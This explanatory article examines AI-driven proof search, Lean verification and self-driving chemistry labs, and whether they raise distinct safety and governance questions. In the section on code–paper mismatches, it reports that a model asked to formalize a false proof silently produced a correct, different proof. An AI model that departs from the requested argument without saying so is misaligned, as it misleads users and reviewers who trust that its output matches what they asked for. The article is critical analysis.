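# Does AI-driven research in pure mathematics and chemistry raise distinct safety and governance questions?

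## What is being accelerated, and what would make a safety question distinct

In AI-driven research in pure mathematics and chemistry, AI models do work that trained mathematicians and chemists used to do themselves: finding proofs, choosing reactions to try, planning experiments and, through laboratory robots, carrying them out. Pure mathematics studies numbers, shapes and abstract structures without aiming at a particular application, and chemistry studies substances and how they change into one another. In May 2026, the AI company OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry (Schneier on Security, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, 2026). The same year, a robot in Warsaw that chose its own experiments found four new chemical reactions.

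Faster AI-driven discovery in pure mathematics and chemistry may raise distinct safety and governance problems, or only those that any powerful AI system and any productive science raise. The answer depends on what a result is in each field, what exactly has become faster, and what "distinct" should mean.

### Results in mathematics

A mathematical result is usually a theorem, a precise claim with a proof. Until someone proves it, the claim is a conjecture, which mathematicians have reason to believe but cannot yet derive. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Computers have confirmed it for an enormous range of numbers, but it remains a conjecture because no finite set of examples covers all even numbers.

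A proof covers every case by deriving the claim step by step from accepted starting points. For example, any two even numbers can be written as 2a and 2b, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), which is twice a whole number and therefore even. A disproof is also a result, and a single counterexample is enough to disprove a claim about all numbers. An open problem is a precisely stated question that nobody has published an answer to. Many open problems are conjectures, but some ask for a number or a method.

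Research proofs are long and skip steps that a specialist can fill in. Traditionally, referees, experts who read a paper for a journal, have judged whether the gaps are harmless. A proof assistant is software that takes over part of that reading. An author writes the proof as code, and the software's small core, the kernel, accepts or rejects each step by fixed logical rules. In Lean, the proof assistant most used for AI-generated mathematics, the kernel accepts the step from 2a + 2b to 2(a + b) only if the code supplies the rule that permits it, here the distributive law. The check does not depend on how anyone thought of the steps, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains, so it is the same for a person's proof and a model's proof. The kernel itself is not an AI model. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts the "fuzzy and statistical"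 character of modern AI with a checker that is entirely literal.

Mathematicians do not all agree on when a problem counts as solved, and formal verification of a proof can come years before general acceptance. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is a claim about where the zeta function equals zero, which governs how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. A day later the communities around Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication,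 then a wait of at least two years, then general acceptance among mathematicians, according to the Hong Kong site unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證* (2026).

### Results in chemistry

A chemical result is a substance or a reaction that someone can make and measure. Chemists make a substance by synthesis, such as reacting salicylic acid with acetic anhydride to give aspirin. They then use characterization to establish what the experiment has made. An old and simple method is to compare the product's melting point with that of known aspirin. Chromatography, a more informative method, separates a mixture into its components so that a chemist can identify them.

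A new reaction need not yield a new substance. The Warsaw robot, from the Institute of Organic Chemistry of the Polish Academy of Sciences, made more than 3,000 decisions in 30 days about reaction times, temperatures and whether to continue a line of work. Spider's Web's *Polski robot odkrył cztery nowe reakcje* (2026) cautions that these decisions do not equate to 3,000 experiments. Analysis of 100 selected reactions then led to the four new ones, which the article describes as new ways of carrying out a transformation. They strongly favour one of the two mirror-image forms that many molecules have, which is important in making drugs.

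Anyone with a computer and the code can rerun a formal proof, while checking a chemical claim requires a sample, an instrument and someone else able to repeat the work. The contrast is only partial, since mathematicians have adapted their standards of proof to new technology before. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) treats those adaptations as a move towards the natural sciences, which accept well-designed experiments as a source of truth alongside theoretical argument.

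In both fields the AI system is often an agent, a model that works through many steps on its own, using tools such as code or search. AutoLabs, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, is a small example from chemistry. According to R&D World, a chemist states a goal in ordinary language, and a supervising agent has separate sub-agents work out the quantities, the arrangement of vials, and the heating and stirring. Together the sub-agents produce instructions for a laboratory robot. In an automated laboratory, which much of the literature calls a self-driving laboratory, robots carry out experiments that software, sometimes an AI model, has planned.

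### Four meanings of acceleration

The claim that AI accelerates research can mean that there are more results, that each result costs less, that results come sooner, or that people understand more.

Counting results is the easiest and the least reliable of these. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the number of results at 377, and OpenAI has since retracted some of the papers because of mistakes, as the mathematician David Manderscheid notes in CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'*. The total therefore depends on whether one counts papers or results, and on when one counts them. Across the sciences, researchers who work with AI publish about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics that scientists study shrinks by 4.63 percent, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*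 (2026). *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), which covers over a million publications, finds that AI-related research is associated with higher creativity, meaning ideas that are both new and useful. The two findings are compatible, because individual papers can be more inventive while the literature as a whole covers a narrower range of topics. Both are associations, though, and the scientists who took up AI may already have been more productive or inventive.

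The best-controlled evidence on cost in mathematics comes from First Proof, a project that gives AI systems research problems whose solutions the contributors know but have never posted online. *Mathematics in the age of AI*, by the mathematician Terence Tao (2026), summarizes the second batch. Four systems attempted ten problems, experts refereed the answers, and seven problems received at least one solution that needed no more than minor revision. The computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem, excluding the referees' time, which may well have cost more. Lower costs also don't necessarily make research faster. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports that Tao also said he would not finish a paper much faster than before if he left out the extra graphics, code and literature searches that AI makes possible, even though AI brings the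 cost of generating ideas down to almost nothing.

Chemists and materials scientists have tried hardest to measure "sooner". One team found a record-performing catalyst for turning carbon dioxide into propylene in 5 weeks, against an estimated 60 weeks of conventional work, according to *The convergent laboratory* (2026). The 60 weeks are an estimate of work that did not take place. A stricter approach runs two campaigns, one in which an algorithm picks the experiments and one that follows a reference strategy, and compares them. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, define two measures for this. The acceleration factor is a ratio of numbers of experiments:

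AF = (experiments the reference needs to reach a target) / (experiments the algorithm needs)

The enhancement factor holds the number of experiments fixed and compares the best values found so far:

EF = (algorithm's best value after n experiments) / (reference's best value after n experiments)

Suppose the algorithm reaches a yield of 80 percent after 10 experiments. The reference strategy reaches 40 percent after 10 experiments and needs 60 to reach 80 percent. The acceleration factor is then 6, and the enhancement factor at 10 experiments is 2.

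Six is also the median acceleration factor that Adesiji and colleagues found in the literature. This factor usually compares the algorithm with random choice of conditions, so it does not mean that these laboratories work six times as fast as a chemist. Only about 40 percent of the 111 studies they examined benchmarked performance at all, and most of the benchmarks used tables of results from old experiments. The enhancement factor cannot exceed the best attainable value divided by the median one, so a large figure may reflect how poor most conditions are more than how well the algorithm chooses. Neither factor measures elapsed time. The Warsaw robot could analyse 40 to 50 mixtures a day, including nights and weekends, and that alone brings results sooner even if it chooses no better than a person would.

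Understanding is the hardest to measure, and many mathematicians hold that it is the goal of mathematics. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, argues that the goals of mathematics go beyond making true statements. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) describes the disagreement more generally, as one between two accounts of scientific progress. On a knowledge-based account, every correct new result is progress, while on an understanding-based account it is only potential progress until members of the community can explain it, criticize it and build on it. Manderscheid goes further, holding that people who do not know why a piece of mathematics works cannot apply it. That seems too strong, since an engineer can rely on a theorem without having read its proof. His own example supports a narrower claim. Compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets an MRI scanner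 build an image from far fewer measurements, came from people who understood several areas well enough to see how to combine them.

The Riemann proof shows how much these meanings can differ. The Lean code runs to 17 million lines. Alpöge also tried to get a readable version from Claude, but the attempts came to more than 250,000 pages and he did not share them. Independent checkers accepted the answer to a 167-year-old question within about a day, though nobody could then fully explain why the result is true. This was also only one result, and Quanta Magazine describes repeated attempts in which Alpöge's own expertise played a major part, whereas almost all of OpenAI's October results followed from a simple prompt. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively, perhaps immediately, in which case understanding will only have been delayed.

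Tao argues that such cases look strange because the goals of mathematics used to advance together. Someone who solved a hard problem usually also developed a technique, trained students in it and left a theory that others could use, so the number of solved problems was a fair measure of progress toward the other goals. Once people and machines optimize that number for its own sake, it no longer reliably measures that progress.

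Separating these kinds of acceleration matters for safety because they create different dangers. If a weakness in a cipher is discovered five years early, the cipher's users lose five years of preparation, regardless of what the discovery cost or who understands it. Making research cheaper or easier matters most where a lack of money or skill had limited misuse. A large increase in the number of results strains whoever has to check them.

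### A test of distinctness

Almost any AI system can give a wrong answer or assist someone with bad intentions, and almost any science can turn up dangerous knowledge. The claim that mathematics or chemistry raises distinct questions has to mean more than that these things happen there as well. The test used throughout this reference is its own and comes from no law or published standard. A safety or governance question counts as distinct if it meets at least one of three conditions:

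- Route: harm or error arises by a route specific to the field.
- Checking: people check the results in a way that differs from how they check other AI output.
- Coverage: safeguards written for AI in general, or for science in general, miss the problem.

A chatbot that confidently gives a student the wrong answer to an algebra exercise meets none of them. The problem is misplaced trust, and the remedies are the same as when a chatbot gives a wrong date for a history essay.

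The route condition concerns how an output leads to damage. Mathematicians studied elliptic curves, a family of simple equations, for centuries as a curiosity, and these curves now underlie bitcoin and secure web browsing. A theorem about them could in principle weaken a cipher without anyone building a device or handling a substance. In chemistry, the damage comes through physical materials and equipment. A wrong command to a robot can ruin an instrument or start a fire, whereas a false sentence on a screen does nothing until somebody believes it. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* describes a harmless example in which the two companies had AI systems plan 384 experiments for a new reaction. Nearly all of the experiments contained two incompatible ingredients, which neither the chemists nor the AI systems noticed until after the robots had mixed them.

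A person has to read and judge most AI output, such as a summary or a business plan. In mathematics, a program called a kernel can settle whether a formal proof is valid, and in chemistry it takes an instrument to settle what is in the flask. This difference can help make a safety question distinct even when the field's check is stricter than usual, which would make the field safer in that respect. An unusual check can also bring errors that cannot occur where there is only a text, such as a mismatch between a proof's code and the paper that comes with it. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found such a mismatch in the Lean code for OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* adds that Hansen nonetheless thinks the code reflects a genuine solution.

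The coverage condition concerns rules rather than the science. For example, a university might require a risk assessment from whoever runs an experiment. If an agent plans the experiment and a robot runs it overnight, it may be unclear who must provide the assessment, in which case a rule that works well for people leaves a gap.

People who reject field-specific governance would dispute this condition. They would say that a gap in a general rule is a defect in the rule, and that the remedy is a better general rule. Treating the gap as a feature of chemistry would also have the odd consequence that the question stopped being distinct once legislators amended the rule, even though nothing in any laboratory had changed. Mathematicians' own attempt at self-regulation gives the objection some support, because it shows that a field can write rules for itself about problems it shares with other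 fields. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, makes recommendations to mathematicians, their organizations and policymakers on matters such as disclosure of AI use and proper attribution. According to Leiden University (2026), its authors stress that similar issues arise in other academic fields and in the creative industries.

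The condition is worth keeping for a practical reason. The gap stays open until someone repairs the general rule, and people who work in the field are the most likely to notice it. But the objection does limit what coverage alone can establish. If a question meets only this condition, it is distinct only under the rules in force at the time, and better drafting could make it general again. A question about a route to harm that depends on number theory or a chemical reaction would stay distinct however the rules were redrafted.

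## How AI systems find proofs

AI systems look for proofs in three main ways. A program can build a formal proof one step at a time while a proof assistant accepts or rejects each step. A single model can reason at length in ordinary language. Or many agents can work on a problem together and exchange messages. Most of the results that made news in 2026 came from models reasoning in ordinary language, alone or in groups, with a proof assistant used only to check the finished argument.

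### Search guided by a proof assistant

The search starts with a formal statement, which is a theorem that someone has already written in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean. The proof assistant keeps track of the goal, meaning whatever remains to be proved. A model proposes a step, and the proof assistant either rejects it or applies it and returns the new goal. This repeats, and if the search reaches a point where no goal is left, the accepted steps form a complete formal proof.

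To prove the earlier claim that the sum of two even numbers m and n is even, the model might propose writing m as 2a and n as 2b. The proof assistant accepts this, and the goal becomes finding a whole number k for which 2a + 2b = 2k. If the model proposes k = a + b, the distributive law finishes the proof. If it proposes k = ab, the proof assistant accepts that too, because trying a candidate for k breaks no rule. But the remaining goal is then 2a + 2b = 2ab, which is false for most values of a and b, so the search has to go back and try another branch.

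The proof assistant therefore rejects invalid steps but gives little help in finding useful ones. With ten plausible continuations at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 steps, far too many to try, so these systems also estimate which partial proofs are most promising. When the search fails, it has typically run out of time. The proof assistant should reject any invalid proof, but it can accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem if someone mistranslated the problem. The method also cannot start on a problem until someone has defined its concepts in the proof assistant.

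The best-known example is AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, it solved three of the six problems after people translated them into Lean. Together with a separate geometry system, it reached silver-medal standard. Some of the solutions took up to three days. Every Olympiad problem has a fairly short solution that the organizers already know, so success there was only weak evidence that AlphaProof could solve open problems. Axios' *AI is changing math* lists these medal-level results as Google's contribution to the advances it describes.

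### Long reasoning in ordinary language

In this method, a person gives the model the problem in words and formulas. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning, tries approaches, drops those that fail and ends with an argument that resembles a draft paper. Developers train models for this partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that scored well. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) points out that mathematics and programming suit this training because they have clear pass-or-fail tests.

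A model working in ordinary language can draw on any idea in the literature, including ideas that nobody has formalized, and can skip routine steps. But no outside check catches its mistakes, and small error rates compound. If each of 200 steps had a 99 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole argument would have only about a 13 percent chance of being right. Models can reread and repair their work, so real rates will differ, but the likely failure is a convincing text with one false step. A model can also present as new a result that is already in the literature. In January 2026, OpenAI and another company, Harmonic, said that their systems had solved one of the many problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to TechSpot, some mathematicians thought the solution resembled earlier human work.

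The conjecture that an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026 is also Erdős's. It concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and a large square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found arrangements in which the count grows slightly faster than n, and conjectured that nothing does much better, meaning that for any ε above 0, the count stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. A disproof has to supply arrangements with at least n^(1+c) pairs, for some fixed c above 0 and arbitrarily large n.

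OpenAI found the disproof while evaluating an unreleased internal model that outsiders cannot run. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five later papers that build on the work, including one by Bloom, Sawin, Schildkraut and Zhelezov that refutes another well-known conjecture, on sums and products of real numbers. These papers are better evidence for the disproof than the announcement was, because specialists have to study an argument closely to extend it.

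The ten advances that OpenAI published in August came from an internal version of its Astra model. The company says each one resolves a long-standing problem or makes substantial progress on one. One of them concerns Ramsey numbers. It considers groups of points in which every pair is joined by a line in one of k colours. With two colours, any six points must contain a triangle whose sides all have the same colour, while five points can avoid one. The new result shows that the number of points needed to force such a triangle grows faster than any exponential function of k. Another advance shows that a problem related to post-quantum cryptography is hard to solve even approximately.

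OpenAI says that the model produced the mathematical arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. The company also says that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the rates it charges for its Sol model. (Tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write, and developers charge by the token.) That is about $200 per problem, but the figure is unaudited and excludes the cost of training the model and preparing the papers. The ten solutions are also a selection. If the model had failed on nine problems for each one it solved, at the same cost per attempt, the search would have cost $2,000 per solved problem.

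In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express. The newspaper also relays a Scientific American report that a single agent answering a single prompt produced nearly all of the manuscripts. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of about 9 percent. This figure is rough because a group may cover several problems, some results are progress rather than solutions, and the count predates the retractions. The average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of "thinking" by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service. If failed attempts took as much computing as successful ones, the total including failures is about 32 hours per group.

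The systems in First Proof did far better, solving seven of ten problems. The gap between 70 and 9 percent is probably due more to the problems than to the systems. Someone had already solved every First Proof problem, so each was known to have a proof of manageable length. A list of 4,000 open problems is likely to include many that are far too hard for anyone to solve. Still, solving 9 percent of them at a few hours each adds much more new mathematics than solving seven problems that already had solutions.

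### Many agents on one problem

With many agents, the input is a problem and a plan that sets how many agents there are, which version of the problem each receives and which of them can exchange messages. The output is again an argument in ordinary language, although it may combine the work of many agents. The advantage over running one model many times is that one agent can build on another's partial result. But messages between agents can also spread a mistake or draw every agent towards one unpromising idea, and each additional agent raises the cost even if it contributes nothing.

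Anthropic made a fairly small-scale attempt at the Riemann hypothesis in the summer of 2026. Axios reports that a research version of Claude coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half and produced 31 million tokens of output. Employees had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis, and after a first run failed they told it to "believe in yourself". The run substantially improved a related bound that mathematicians had worked on for decades, but it did not prove the hypothesis.

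OpenAI's attempt on the Navier–Stokes problem in September was far larger. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density with velocity u and pressure p, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f  and  ∇ · u = 0

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The right side adds up the push from pressure differences, internal friction (viscosity, with strength ν) and any outside force f. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. Engineers use these equations to design aircraft and forecasters use them to predict the weather, but for about 90 years nobody could say whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth must stay smooth. The alternative is a singularity, or blow-up, in which the speed at some point grows without limit within a finite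 time.

A much simpler equation shows how that can happen. Suppose a quantity y starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square, so that dy/dt = y². The solution is y = 1/(1 − t), which reaches 2 at t = 0.5 and 10 at t = 0.9 and has no finite value at t = 1. In a fluid, viscosity counteracts this kind of growth. The total energy must also stay finite, so the fast region must shrink as it speeds up. For example, if its speed doubles while its volume falls to an eighth, its energy halves. A blow-up in the equations would not predict the behavior of real water, which consists of molecules and cannot move infinitely fast.

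The Clay Mathematics Institute's official version of the problem contains four statements, and a proof of any one settles it. Statements A and B say that smooth solutions always exist when no outside force acts. Statements C and D say that solutions can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove C and D. In its proof, fluid at rest begins to move under a smooth force and forms a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up without limit while its energy stays finite.

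For any smooth motion of the fluid, one can calculate the force that would produce it by solving the equation for f. The hard part is finding a motion whose speed becomes infinite while the calculated force remains smooth. Acceleration, pressure and viscosity must all become enormous and cancel almost exactly. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed this approach before any AI system used it.

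On 1 September, OpenAI set agents to work on the six Millennium Prize Problems that were still open and on some easier problems. The Clay institute offers a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium problems, and OpenAI's staff had heard rumours that other researchers had solved two of them. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said of the six, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle a version of one of the easier problems, the blow-up question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.

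The group that found the Navier–Stokes proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on 5 September. The often-quoted 88 hours are counted from when OpenAI launched the first agents, so they include earlier, smaller stages of the work. GPT-6 Astra, a different model, then spent 17 hours formalizing and verifying the proof in Lean. The Navier–Stokes work took about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages, or very roughly 13 million tokens and 270 messages for each of 10,000 agents. The whole effort, including the problems the agents did not solve, took about 300 billion tokens.

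Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". In an outside estimate, the programmer Simon Willison used the public price of GPT-6 Astra to put the cost of 300 billion tokens at $15 million. At that price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million. The internal model's running cost is not public. The token counts behind Willison's estimate come from OpenAI, as do the numbers of agents, messages and hours, and nobody outside the company can repeat the run.

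### How much people steered

The statement that 10,000 agents solved the problem in 88 hours omits much of the human direction. OpenAI's staff chose the problems and assigned separate groups of agents to the versions that would prove smoothness and those that would disprove it. After the Euler result, they decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, and they replaced the model with a further-trained version during the run. They also used Codex, the company's programming agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. TechSpot reports that Dan Roberts, one of the researchers, compared this to "a bumblebee cross-pollinating across different groups". The successful group received insights this way.

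None of this supplied the proof, and OpenAI says the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results. But choosing which partial result deserves more effort is a large part of what a senior mathematician does for a research group, and the published figures do not show whether the agents would have succeeded without that guidance. The researchers behind the rumour, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had been working with AI tools on a closely related problem, and Buckmaster has questioned what OpenAI knew of their work. OpenAI denies having seen it before its release but says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

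Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November involved closer collaboration between one person and a model. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026), he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and Claude then supplied key steps. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) describes one of these steps. The argument uses a chain of theta lifts, which map functions with one kind of symmetry to functions with another, and Claude suggested making the length of the chain the square root of X, a quantity in the argument. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he had only a limited command of some of the mathematics it used. The proof also covers a generalized form of the hypothesis for Dirichlet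 L-functions, though unwire.hk notes that it does not cover wider conjectures about other L-functions.

The October papers needed far less direction during the search. For most of them, the human contribution was a precise question, often posed decades earlier.

### Where the largest claims stand

Mathematicians took the Navier–Stokes announcement seriously from the first day, mainly because it came with a Lean proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) said that the formal check gave them confidence, but still included the caveat "if the result holds up". Two days after the announcement, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called it a milestone and said that a major open problem "may finally have been resolved". The paper is 166 pages long, according to Science News' *AI may have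 solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*. By early December, people had still not verified the result with the same confidence as the Riemann proof, according to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, citing the BBC.

Even a fully accepted proof of statement C would not settle statement A, which concerns a fluid with no outside force and which many mathematicians regard as the central question. A blow-up that needs a force does not contradict statement A. Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's use of a specially designed force caused controversy for this reason. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper that claims a blow-up without any force, but this claim is less well established than OpenAI's result. Hindustan Times reported in late November that nobody outside the team had confirmed that the formal statement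 matched the real problem, and that the team had yet to release a numerical certificate on which the proof depends.

OpenAI also says it has solved half of a third Millennium problem. Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces of physics, and the problem asks for a proof that the theory is mathematically sound and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI announced a proof of the first part on 26 October. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five outside physicists convened by the company said on 10 November that they were satisfied, after checking that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem. They published the code, but OpenAI's 1,147-page version in ordinary language had not appeared. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, called the proof a "very important milestone".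 The proof extends a programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. Witten sees no comparable groundwork for the second part and guesses that it is "pretty far off".

The Clay Mathematics Institute has awarded no prize for any of these results, and OpenAI says it does not intend to claim one for Navier–Stokes. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that its rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that it had not decided whether Alpöge should receive the Riemann prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls the Riemann announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and refers to "claims" that the Navier–Stokes problem has been settled. The institute acknowledges that formal verification was far less developed when it wrote the rules, but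 keeps their two principles, that a solution must be correct and that mathematicians must broadly accept it because they understand it.

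## What a machine-checked proof guarantees and what it leaves open

A proof assistant can help with only one of the Clay institute's two principles, correctness. When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the code, but only people can judge whether that statement is the theorem they intended. Much of the mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026 has never been checked in Lean.

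### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type, meaning a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type. In ordinary programming, 7 has the type "whole number", and passing a piece of text to a function that takes a number is an error. In Lean, "6 is even" is also a type, and its objects are proofs that 6 is even. Lean's kernel checks a proof by working out the object's type and comparing it with the claimed type.

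Suppose the library contains the theorem that if n is even, then n + 2 is even. Lean stores this theorem as a function that takes a number n and a proof that n is even, and returns a proof that n + 2 is even. An author who has a proof that 4 is even can apply the function to 4 and that proof. The kernel checks that the proof is about the number supplied, calculates that 4 + 2 is 6, and accepts the result as a proof that 6 is even. If the author instead supplies the number 5 with the proof that 4 is even, the types do not match and the kernel rejects it. A research proof consists of an enormous number of such steps, nested inside one another.

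People and models rarely write these objects directly. They write short commands called tactics, such as an instruction to simplify an equation, and Lean expands each tactic into the detailed object. The kernel checks only the finished objects and rejects any invalid ones, so, according to Lean's reference manual, bugs in tactics do not threaten the soundness of the system. A reader can therefore trust a proof of 17 million lines without trusting the person or model that wrote it.

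A reader of a machine-checked proof still relies on the formal statement, the definitions it imports, the axioms, the kernel and the computer set-up that ran the check. According to Lean's manual, the check marks beside an accepted theorem are meaningful only if the formal statement corresponds to the intended one and the people who wrote the imported libraries are honest.

Axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof, are the easiest of these to inspect. Three are standard, and they cover how to treat equivalent statements, how to group equivalent objects and how to choose an element from a non-empty collection. An author can add others, even the theorem itself, but Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. It also flags "sorry", a placeholder for an unfinished part of a proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* examined the ten main files behind OpenAI's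 August results and found no placeholders and only the three standard axioms. The files also don't use a shortcut that hands part of the checking to Lean's compiler, a much larger program than the kernel.

Definitions take more work to check, because each one builds on others. Mathlib contains over 100,000 of them, according to the encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)*, and hardly any user has read more than a fraction. Heavy use gives some protection, because if Mathlib defined prime numbers wrongly, familiar theorems about primes would fail and somebody would notice. A definition that a model wrote last week for a single project has not been tested this way.

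### Whether the statement is the right one

Statement fidelity, the match between a formal statement and what mathematicians mean by the theorem, can fail in very simple cases. In Lean, natural numbers are never negative, and subtracting one from another must give a natural number. By convention, the answer is 0 whenever the ordinary answer would be negative, so 2 − 5 equals 0.

The claim that some positive whole numbers x and y satisfy x² − 2y² = 0 is false, because it would make the square root of 2 equal to the fraction x/y, and no such fraction exists. If someone writes the claim in Lean with natural numbers, however, x = 1 and y = 1 give 1 − 2, which Lean evaluates to 0. The formal statement is true, and the kernel correctly accepts a one-line proof of it. The author can fix this by using integers, which include the negative numbers, or by writing the equation as x² = 2y².

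A theorem can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. For example, one can prove that every even prime number above 2 is a perfect square. Suppose n is such a number. Since n is even and greater than 2, it is divisible by 2 and so is not prime, which is a contradiction. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the same argument proves both that n is a perfect square and that it is not. Both theorems are valid but worthless because no such n exists.

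The conflict is obvious with even primes, but in research it may lie between two of a dozen technical conditions. Authors can guard against it by also proving that at least one object satisfies all the conditions. For example, according to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem, there is a smooth force for which no smooth solution exists. If the formal definition of "solution" had accidentally included an impossible requirement, the theorem would have been easy to prove and would have had nothing to do with fluids. Hansen thinks the code reflects a genuine solution, which suggests that it does not have this fault.

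A fidelity problem arose in late 2025, when Harmonic's system Aristotle produced a valid Lean proof of problem 124 in a well-known online collection of Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the collection, pointed out that the proof settled an easier version than the one Erdős and three co-authors had published in 1996. The problem is about writing large numbers as sums of powers, and the easier version allows 1 to count as a power. The proof is correct for that version, but the claim to have solved the 1996 problem was wrong.

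Such mistakes are hard to catch because they produce no visible error. The *Leiden Declaration* warns that plausible but unreliable arguments are a danger in formal proofs as well as ordinary ones, because the difficulty moves to translating between the computer's version of a concept and the human one. It suggests that mathematical organizations might require human descriptions of the central arguments in automated results.

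### When the code and the paper differ

Even if the formal statement is faithful, the written paper that comes with the code may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, describe how a model typically turns a written proof into a formal one. The model starts from a correct formal statement, drafts Lean code with the written proof as a guide, and revises the code until Lean accepts it. This process does not test whether the accepted code follows the written argument. If that argument is wrong, the model can produce code that Lean accepts only by departing from it.

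They show this with the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but they gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². That product is −1 at x = 0, whereas p(0) is 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, but it returned a correct proof that used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the code might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

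The Navier–Stokes mismatches are subtler. One lemma in OpenAI's paper controls the solution of an auxiliary equation by the derivatives, or rates of change, of the function fed into it. The paper claims that four more derivatives of the input than of the output are enough. The corresponding Lean theorem needs five, so the code proves less than the paper claims. For an estimate concerning pressure, the code proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative estimate has only the paper's own argument for it, which someone needs to referee in the usual way.

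OpenAI can partly answer this criticism. It describes the code as a formalization of the paper's "results", and the code does prove the main one. The company also told Hindustan Times that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The criticism therefore applies mainly to readers who assume that Lean checked every page of the paper.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the task is harder than the halting problem, deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. That result concerns all possible texts, so it is still possible to compare one paper with one file. When they pointed GPT-6 Astra to the two passages and asked for discrepancies, it identified each in a little over three minutes, although confirming them by hand was slow.

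### Bugs in the checker

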